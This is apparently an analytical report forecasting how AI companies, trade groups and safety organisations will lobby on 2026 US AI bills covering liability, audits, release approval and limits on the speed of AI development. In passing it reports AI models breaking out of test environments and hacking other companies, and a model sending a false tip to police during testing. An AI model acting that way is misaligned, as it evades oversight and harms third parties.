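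The best argument for such a shield is that developers will accept audits or disclosure in exchange for it that they would otherwise resist. Haykel calls the shield the "carrot." The exchange is fair to the public only if the audits or disclosure are worth as much as the lawsuits would have been. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability."

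The method predicted OpenAI's position, since the company had earlier opposed bills that would make AI labs liable, but it did not predict Anthropic's. Anthropic trains models large enough for the shield to cover, and in the example above immunity would save a developer $2 million a year compared with negligence and $7 million compared with strict liability. Anthropic may have valued its reputation for safety more than those savings. It may also think its rivals are less careful and so have more to lose in court. Capitol Fax also quoted Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who gave the bill a slim chance of passing.

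### Lawsuits instead of regulation

The method predicted that investors would fear liability. Its most surprising failure is in Washington, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate," according to Stanciuc. David Sacks agrees and prefers product liability to an approval regime, as does the investor Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future.

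They may risk little by supporting existing liability law, because that law is weak. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." Praising existing liability law while opposing new rules looks a lot like hedging. A good test is whether Sacks or Lonsdale would endorse a bill that closes the gap, such as the CLAIM Act.

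Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but argues that this is not a reason to reject regulation. A country can have safety standards for cars and still let crash victims sue.

The economic case for liability is that developers know more about their models than any agency does. If they have to pay for any harm their models cause, they can choose the cheapest way to prevent it, and a company that harms nobody pays nothing. Weil argued for strict liability on frontier models in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024).

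But this works only when the company can afford to pay. The start-up in the example causes $5 million a year in expected harm, but its owners expect to lose only $50,000, so they have one percent of the incentive they should have. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Even a $500 billion company is judgment-proof against a $5 trillion catastrophe, the kind of harm that most worries AI safety advocates. A law could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers are unlikely to cover losses on that scale.

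The economic argument against liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but collect only part of the benefit. A developer who releases a free model earns almost nothing from the companies and researchers who use it, so strict liability could make releasing it irrational even if it does far more good than harm. This argument is strong for ordinary harms, and it explains much of the resistance from open-weight developers. It is weaker for disasters, because very few models are useful enough to justify a real chance of causing a disaster. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill avoids part of this objection by applying only to catastrophic harm, though its one-page summary also says that open-weight releases "carry responsibility."

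Whatever Bessent and Sacks intend, their statements matter for a forecast because a White House that has publicly praised liability will find it awkward to lobby against a liability bill. The higher of Baumgartner and colleagues' two starting points for challengers, 24 percent rather than 6, therefore fits the CLAIM Act better than it fits a licensing bill.

### The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act

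The SAFE AI Act is the first frontier safety bill with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, to include broad liability. Hashim and colleagues called that part of the December draft ambitious. When the three sponsors published their outline on November 19, their statements discussed outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers but not liability (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Business groups have therefore had little time to respond to the liability provision.

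The clause covers actions nobody intended, such as the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police during testing, so it avoids the main objection to SB 1047, liability for other people's misuse of a model. Incidents like that have already happened, so developers can expect some claims every year, most of them small. The chance of an enormous claim would still be as uncertain as in the example.

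OpenAI and Google will probably resist the clause or ask for a cap on damages. They could also ask for a safe harbor for developers whose models pass the government tests that other parts of the bill would require. Anthropic will probably accept liability in principle and argue over the standard of care. Open-weight developers will probably care most about who pays when someone else has modified the model.

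Banks, retailers and other deployers will probably mostly stay out of the fight, because the clause would put the loss on developers. Trade associations that represent both deployers and developers may find it hard to agree on a letter. If the US Chamber of Commerce fights the clause as hard as its California counterpart fought SB 1047, businesses fear liability even when someone else would pay, and forecasters should expect them to unite against any liability rule, however narrow.

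## Evaluation mandates, release approval and limits on speed

The SAFE AI Act's liability clause applies only after a model has done something wrong. Other parts of the draft would let officials test a model before its release, block the release, or limit how fast models improve. Companies would be expected to fight a measure harder the more control it takes from them. Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this prediction for testing and audits, but fit it badly for limits on speed, which the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly asked for.

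### Five steps of control

A hypothetical developer releases four models a year, each earning $50 million a month more than the one it replaces. An outside audit costs $3 million a year. If a government review delays each release by a month, the company loses $200 million a year, about 67 times the cost of the audit. If officials refuse to approve a model, the company loses $50 million for every month the refusal lasts. A rule that makes the company wait three months before starting to build each new model costs $150 million per model, and more if rivals don't have to wait.

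| Step | What the company gives up | Predicted resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Staff time, for as long as it chooses | Almost none |
| Mandatory outside audits | A fee, and some of its secrets | Mild from large developers, stronger from trade associations |
| Government testers inside the company | Control over who sees unreleased models | Moderate, mostly over secrecy |
| Approval before release | The release date | Strong, especially from open-weight developers |
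| Limits on the rate of capability growth | The pace of its research | Strongest, with chipmakers and investors joining in |

### Voluntary commitments in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must find another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

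The method would have predicted that most companies would sign, and that Meta, which published its models' weights, would be the most likely to refuse. But Mistral also publishes weights, and it signed. The code also has a chapter on copyright, which xAI called overreach, so Meta's refusal is weak evidence of how companies feel about safety testing.

Meta did sign a voluntary accord at the White House 14 months later, on September 29, 2026. The other signers were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding."

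By December 31 each company must also form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls, according to Stan. The companies then have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls. They will therefore hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. This is a very small burden, and none of the six resisted. Unlike the EU code, the accord has no legal backing, which may be why Meta found it easier to sign.

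The accord also said that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. On the day the companies signed it, a single objection in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The Senate can pass a bill quickly only if no member objects. Objecting takes a senator almost no effort and requires no lobbying, so a forecaster should not count the objection as evidence of an industry campaign.

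### Audits in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required outside audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. A violation would have cost a developer up to $1 million.

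The trade association NetChoice attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" and said it could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner. Most of the other objections the Examiner reported were about preemption. As the method predicted, trade associations objected to this draft's audits more than the developers did.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 21. It kept the audits and added an emergency power over dangerous models. It also raised the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). California's experience with SB 1047 suggests that larger potential costs should bring more opposition.

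Instead, OpenAI, one of the companies that would pay them, supported parts of the bill, including the audits. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers this at a roundtable on September 15. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside audits. Because it endorsed only parts of the bill, OpenAI could still lobby against the penalties or the emergency power.

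### Are these audits any good?

No large accounting firm registered in support of California's bills, though auditors might be expected to lobby for audits. The nearest thing to an auditors' lobby in Washington is Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification and applauded the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Under the bill, Congress would set one standard, that developers adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and competing auditors would work out how to test whether developers meet it.

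Competition could also weaken audits, because developers that can choose their auditors have a reason to pick lenient ones, and auditors may go easy on developers to win business. The license is supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only if CAISI has enough staff to notice bad audits. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce it, the June draft was "just words on paper."

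The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors could. The SAFE AI Act takes roughly this approach, while the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, rely on private organizations. If Congress seriously considers the government version, would-be auditors will probably ask for a role in it, because they would otherwise lose the market the other two bills would give them.

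### Why leading companies accepted audits

In 2024, most large developers opposed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. By 2026, six companies had promised to hire auditors, and OpenAI had endorsed a federal mandate. This change has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in mid-2026 | OpenAI's federal endorsement and the accord both came in September, after a summer of incidents | Illinois had passed an audit mandate in May, and OpenAI had already backed state laws |
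| Expected regulation | Companies faced audits in Illinois anyway, and Senate negotiators were drafting stronger rules | A company that expects a law doesn't have to endorse it |
| Hope of preemption | The July bill would have overridden state rules on audits | All six signed the accord, which overrides nothing |
| Advantage over smaller rivals | Large companies can absorb a fixed cost more easily | Small developers would be exempt |

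The incidents explain the timing well. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organizations cited several whistleblowers and a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" that summer. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies, according to her office. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the June draft, according to LawAI.

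Those incidents probably affected companies mainly by making regulation seem more likely, so the first two explanations are hard to separate. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An audit seems mild by comparison. A developer that expected Illinois to audit it would also have paid little extra for a federal audit, which is the home state effect.

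Preemption may explain why OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act in particular. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the July version promised "a uniform national standard" on audits, transparency and reporting. Trahan's November revision removed preemption but kept the audits. If OpenAI still supports the audits, hope of preemption was not its main reason, but the explanation will look much stronger if OpenAI stops voicing support.

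The idea that large companies want audits to hurt smaller ones has the least support. The June draft would not have required audits of developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and $3 million is only 0.6 percent of revenue for a company at that threshold. Companies that wanted to burden their rivals would be asking Congress to lower the threshold. A lower threshold would also give start-ups and their investors a direct reason to fight the bill.

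Expected regulation seems to be the best single explanation for companies' support of audits, since it accounts for both the accord and OpenAI's endorsement. In that case, companies might stop supporting audits if Congress lost interest. How companies carry out the accord will be an early test, because hiring a serious auditor, giving it access to unreleased models and publishing the results would go well beyond what they need to do to please the White House.

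### Testers inside companies

Schiff wrote in September that some of the best proposals involved putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, and was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside labs. The method predicted moderate resistance to this measure, but the company most likely to host the evaluators has asked for them.

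Inside testers may worry a company less than the table suggests. They see a model early, so they can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, and they need not delay a release if they work alongside the company's own staff. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government testers examine models before companies use them, even internally, and by requiring models to meet government standards. Companies will probably accept the testers more readily than the standards. They are likely to focus their requests on security clearances, limits on what testers may copy, and a ban on sharing findings with other agencies.

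The last of these matters especially to Anthropic, which has been fighting the Pentagon in court. A company in that position could welcome safety testers and still worry about who else would read their reports.

### Release approval without a licensing law

The United States already has a form of release approval, though Congress has never passed one. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary process for the government to review models before release. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news," but OpenAI complied. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company a green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concluded that this formalized government approval for releasing frontier models.

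Companies did not sue or campaign against the practice, which is much less resistance than the table predicts for release approval. One reason is that the government only asked, so there was no statute to challenge. The delay was also short, and refusing would have risked a company's relationship with an administration that buys AI and can make trouble for companies in many other ways. Forecasters should therefore consider what officials can do in practice as well as whether a rule is legally binding.

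Some of the criticism came from Congress, where Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators complained in August that the reviews were unpredictable and the standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). One of them, Schiff, has a bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

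If they are right, developers should resist the MONITOR Act less than they would have resisted a licensing bill in 2024. The Act would replace an informal approval with one that has published rules, and companies often prefer rules they can plan around. But it would also outlast the current administration, so a developer that expects the informal reviews to end with this president, or to become more lenient, has a good reason to fight it. The bill was only two days old on December 5, so the lack of organized opposition by then means little.

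The strength of any approval rule depends on its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and developers could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. With too few staff, CAISI would often miss deadlines and the requirement would mean little. Without a deadline, the same shortage would keep models off the market. Companies that can't defeat an approval requirement will therefore probably ask for a short deadline, with automatic approval when it passes. If they get one, they will have less reason to support a bigger budget for CAISI.

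### Open-weight developers

An approval requirement is much riskier for developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't recall a model if the regulator later finds a problem. A careful regulator would therefore demand more evidence for open-weight models and refuse a larger share of them. Suppose it refuses 2 percent of closed models and 20 percent of open-weight ones, and each refusal costs the developer $100 million. The expected cost per model is then $2 million for a company that keeps its weights private and $20 million for one that releases them.

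Open-weight developers can argue that their models let researchers find flaws, and that Chinese developers would keep releasing weights whatever Congress did. Supporters of release approval can answer that checking a model before release matters most when the release can't be undone. Both arguments are reasonable, but a regulator can't use either to determine how dangerous a particular model is.

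Audits should worry open-weight developers less. An auditor can examine a model before release without taking responsibility for what others do with it later, and most of these developers are too small for the federal proposals to cover. If they oppose an audit bill, it probably contains something else they object to, such as a continuing duty to monitor or shut down every copy.

### Safety groups that oppose weak bills

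ARI supports mandatory audits but has not supported every bill that contains them. In June, a safety group said the Obernolte-Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI responded to the next version in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

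The September letter set out what its 20 signatories would accept. They wanted the government, not companies, to write binding safety standards, independent audits to be mandatory, and states to keep the right to go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which rarely work on the same issue.

Trahan's revised bill now meets the request about states, but according to Hashim and colleagues it still has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act meets all three requests. Safety groups will probably support it, and how they treat the FRONTIER Act will probably depend on whether they see it as a first step toward a stronger law or a substitute for one. If congressional leaders take up only the FRONTIER Act, some of these groups are likely to demand amendments, and a few may oppose the bill outright. They would be less likely to do so if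 no stronger bill existed.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the July version "still a visibility bill at heart." The essay was fairly positive about the bill because it is useful to see what companies are doing, and the emergency power gives the government a way to respond. The essay is commentary, but it shows why people with similar fears about AI can disagree about a moderate bill.

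### Who wants a limit on speed

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, later had more than 1,300 signers, including chief executives, company founders and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call.

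This looks like a clear failure of the method, which predicted that developers would unite against limits on speed. Part of the explanation is that a company can want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. The payoffs below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Rival races | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Company races** | Company earns 6, rival earns 6 | Company earns 10, rival earns 2 |
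| **Company slows** | Company earns 2, rival earns 10 | Company earns 8, rival earns 8 |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each earns $6 billion a year. If they slowed together, each would earn $8 billion, because they would spend less on computing power and have fewer accidents. A government-enforced limit on both would therefore be worth $2 billion a year to each. But if a foreign developer exempt from the limit took $3 billion a year in sales from each, each would earn only $5 billion, less than by racing, and both would oppose the limit. This may be why the employees asked for an international effort and not just an American law.

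The method went wrong because it counted how a limit would hurt each company but not how it would help that company by holding back its rivals. Before predicting resistance, a forecaster should ask who else the limit would bind.

Supporting a slowdown in general also requires little commitment. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, made more specific proposals, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposals go further than Anthropic's leaked draft bill, so they are another standard for judging the promised revision.

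On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only as safeguards improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. This may be an honest technical disagreement, but which company reaches a limit first also depends on the measure chosen. Even developers that want a limit are therefore likely to disagree about how to define it.

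### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios. The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. Every company would have to pay for risk assessments and outside tests, and if the law had no size threshold, the expense would burden small developers most. A cap on computing power could also preserve the current ranking of companies, because those behind could no longer catch up by spending more.

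The waiting period would usually hold back the leading company while others caught up, because it would apply when a company had a much stronger model than before. A company trying to protect its lead would have little reason to propose it. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the plan would count as capture only if it also harmed the public, and the two sides disagree about whether slower AI development would do that. Voters seem to lean toward Amodei's side. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

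Sacks's criticism is a statement rather than a campaign, but it matters because he advises the president. His opposition to the plan also makes the White House less likely to support speed limits, whatever the companies want.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that would regulate speed directly. CAISI could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities," or on inputs such as computing power. It could also require human oversight of research, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI development. The bill leaves the limits to CAISI, so companies could support it in public and then argue for loose limits during rulemaking, where few voters would notice. They would have plenty of time to do so, because most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

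Chipmakers and cloud companies have more reason to resist, since a cap on inputs would cut their sales without saving them anything. Nvidia signed the White House accord, which contains no such cap. Investors in smaller labs would also lose if a limit stopped those labs from catching up. None of them has had much time yet to respond to the SAFE AI Act's text. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill that would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research, is a useful comparison because it sets no limits. If Nvidia fights the cap and ignores the monitoring bill, its objection is to lost sales, not federal oversight of AI.

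### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

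A lawsuit on behalf of all subscribers gets around the collective action problem, because the lawyers do the organizing and only a few subscribers need to sign up. A forecaster listing everyone a slowdown would burden would probably have left subscribers out, or judged them too scattered to act, because each has very little at stake. Suppose a slowdown makes a chatbot worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers. Each loses $12 a year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Together they lose $120 million, which American antitrust law would triple to $360 million if they won. Lawyers who took a quarter would earn $90 million, so even a 1 in 50 chance of winning would be worth $1.8 million to them.

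The suit may well fail. Companies can generally support a policy in public, and even lobby for it together, without breaking antitrust law. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had agreed with one another to slow down, and several chief executives endorsing the same idea is weak evidence of that. Even if it fails, the suit makes private cooperation riskier, so lawyers will advise companies not to discuss the pace of development with competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

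The threat of such lawsuits gives developers another reason to want a law. If Congress or an agency orders every company to slow down, a company that obeys has not made an agreement with its competitors. Companies that favor a slowdown are therefore likely to press for legislation rather than rely on a pledge. The subscribers' lawyers are unlikely to oppose them in Congress, since they would have no one to sue over a slowdown required by law.

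## Writing and scoring a forecast: three federal bills

A prediction that companies in favor of a slowdown will press Congress for a law cannot be proved wrong, because it names no company, bill or date. Almost any speech by a chief executive would seem to confirm it. Forecasters can write better predictions about three bills that Congress could take up in 2027: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act.

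### A statement that can be proved wrong

A forecast needs a named actor, an act anyone can observe, a bill or provision, a deadline and a probability. "OpenAI will resist strong federal rules" includes only the actor. A better version is "There is a 25 percent chance that, by June 30, 2027, OpenAI will publicly ask Congress to pass a bill that requires outside audits and leaves stricter state laws in force."

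The forecaster should decide in advance how to count doubtful cases. OpenAI's September endorsement of the FRONTIER Act's audits would not count here, because the company did not ask Congress to pass the bill.

Every pending bill also lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but that number won't carry over to the next Congress. A forecast should therefore cover successors, meaning bills with the same name or bills that their sponsors describe as replacements. If nobody introduces a successor, forecasts about who will oppose it aren't scored. Otherwise, a forecaster who predicted no opposition would get credit only because there was no bill to oppose.

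### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Members of Congress introduced nearly 70,000 bills from 2001 to 2015, and 2,513 of them (3.6 percent) became law, according to *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2017). Some of those laws were uncontentious, such as those that named post offices.

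The forecaster then adjusts for what is unusual about the bill, which is easiest to do in odds. A 3.6 percent chance is odds of about 1 to 27. Suppose priorities of the party that controls Congress are eight times as common among bills that become law as among bills that fail. For a priority bill, the odds rise to 8 to 27, or 23 percent. Suppose also that a skeptical White House is only 0.3 times as common among bills that become law as among bills that fail. If the bill faces one, the odds fall to about 1 to 11, or 8 percent. Because 2027 is the first year of a two-year Congress and many laws pass near the end, the chance that this particular bill becomes law in 2027 is perhaps 4 percent.

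The factors of 8 and 0.3 are guesses, so it helps to check the 8 percent estimate against another source. It falls between the 6 and 24 percent starting points from the study of 98 lobbying issues.

Opposition has a much higher base rate. At least one of three trade associations (CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress) publicly opposed each of five recent measures: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Connecticut's SB 5 and the Great American AI Act. The rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a forecast of six out of seven, or 86 percent, instead of 100 percent.

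The choice of which past bills to use for comparison can matter more than the arithmetic. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026. A forecaster who relied on the 11 that Saxena found stuck between committee and the House floor would give next year's bills almost no chance of a House vote, but Democrats will now set the House schedule.

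### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the first two happen. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Someone who always said 0.5 would score 0.25 whatever happened.

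Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks an event has a 60 percent chance can expect to score 0.24 by forecasting 60 percent, but 0.33 by exaggerating to 90 percent.

A low score doesn't always show skill, though. If 4 percent of bills become law, a forecaster who says 4 percent for every bill will score about 0.04 without reading any of them. The fair test is whether a forecaster scores better than someone who uses only the base rates on the same questions.

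### How accurate policy forecasts have been

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

Crowds have done better. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Averaging the volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to those who had done well before, was more accurate than relying on individuals. About an hour of training, including how to use base rates, improved scores by roughly 10 percent. Most of the questions were about world affairs, not bills.

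Nay trained statistical models on bills from earlier Congresses and tested them on bills from later ones. When a bill was new, its context, such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party, predicted enactment better than its text did. Once members had amended it, the latest text predicted enactment better than context. A forecaster in January should therefore pay more attention to a bill's sponsor than to its wording.

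In 2024, language models forecast almost as well as the crowd on public forecasting sites. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched the news and then answered questions from those sites. Its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed. Anyone who tests a newer model on old bills has to make sure its training data doesn't include the outcomes.

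Predictions about AI bills have had mixed results in 2026. In June, many observers thought the Great American AI Act was unlikely to get out of committee or through the House, partly because some companies and legislators opposed it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAIAA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Its sponsors replaced it with a shorter bill the next month. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A month later, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating a bill, probably the same one, but still seemed a long way from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

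Most of this evidence is about whether events happen, not about which companies will oppose a bill. It is a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, but it can't show how accurate forecasts of resistance will be.

### The outlook in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and Representative Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become Speaker (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Senator John Hickenlooper wrote in a November 19 letter that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). With 56, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to override a veto.

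Some Republicans might agree to parts of these bills. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal have pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill, Solender reported. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue." The White House is a bigger obstacle. In June it was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It has since accepted audits, but only as a voluntary pledge.

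In late November, Senate Democrats wanted to move quickly but were still debating how, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen as the party considered who should lead it, asking for a plan for regulation from the first day. His letter called for outside evaluation of models and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people in control.

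The choice of leader could affect resistance as well as speed. In 2023 Schumer ran much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) called this a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. If Culpepper is right that business does best when few voters are paying attention, companies should prefer private meetings to public hearings.

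The House sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act do not control whether it advances. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, but neither had a leadership role there when they published their first draft, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP noted. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut that draft within days, and describes a party divided between compromise and sweeping rules. The committee's next leaders may therefore prefer to write their own bill.

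None of the three bills is in final form. Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking experts for suggestions in late November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The MONITOR Act is only days old.

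### Who is likely to fight each provision

The table gives each group's expected side and the strength of its likely action. A 1 means a statement or letter, a 2 means repeated lobbying or testimony, and a 3 means paid advertising, a lawsuit or election spending. "Quiet" means no visible action.

| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Open-weight developers | Trade associations | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
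| Outside audits (FRONTIER, MONITOR) | For, 2: its own draft bill included them | For, 1: it endorsed them in September | Quiet: most are too small to be covered | Against, 2: fees and trade secrets | For, 2: a central demand |
| Government testers and standards (SAFE) | For, 1: Amodei asked for evaluators inside labs | Against, 1: standards could delay a launch | Against, 1: officials may set a higher bar for open models | Against, 2: officials would see members' secrets | For, 2: they want the government to write the standards |
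| Power to block a dangerous model (all three) | Against the terms, 2: it wants a court to decide | Against the terms, 1: a lost launch costs far more than an audit | Against, 1: they can't recall a released model | Against, 2: a large contingent cost | For, 2: audits alone stop nothing |
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | Against the terms, 2: a hostile official could refuse | Against the terms, 1: it accepts informal reviews but will want a deadline | Against, 2: they expect more refusals | Against, 3: the costliest delay for members | For, 1: some would settle for the blocking power |
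| Liability for unintended actions (SAFE) | For, 1: it will argue over the standard of care | Against, 2: it backed a liability shield in Illinois | Against, 2: others may modify their models | Against, 2: judgments could be enormous | For, 1: it is secondary to standards |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities (SAFE) | For, 1: Amodei wants to pace development | For, 1: it will argue over how to measure growth | Against, 1: a cap could stop them catching up | Against, 2: chip and cloud companies would lose sales | For, 2: the only direct control on speed |
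| Stricter state laws stay in force (all three) | Quiet: it promised to narrow its own language on state laws | Against, 2: it wants one national rule | Against, 1: many sets of rules are hard for small teams | Against, 3: preemption is their main demand | For, 2: states have acted while Congress has not |

These forecasts cover the bills as their sponsors described them in early December. Anthropic's entry on blocking a model is based on the draft the company circulated in October, under which the court would have decided "without deference" to the Commerce Department, according to Hashim. The entry on open-weight developers and audits depends on the size thresholds. The July version of the FRONTIER Act reserved its heavier tiers for developers that had spent heavily on AI over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If Congress lowered those thresholds, the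 forecast of "quiet" would probably be wrong.

The table leaves out Google, Nvidia and the large investors. Google will probably act through trade associations, while Nvidia and the investors have the most reason to fight limits on growth. The audits also draw criticism for reasons other than cost. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics have attacked outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act could use the same argument against any auditors the government licenses.

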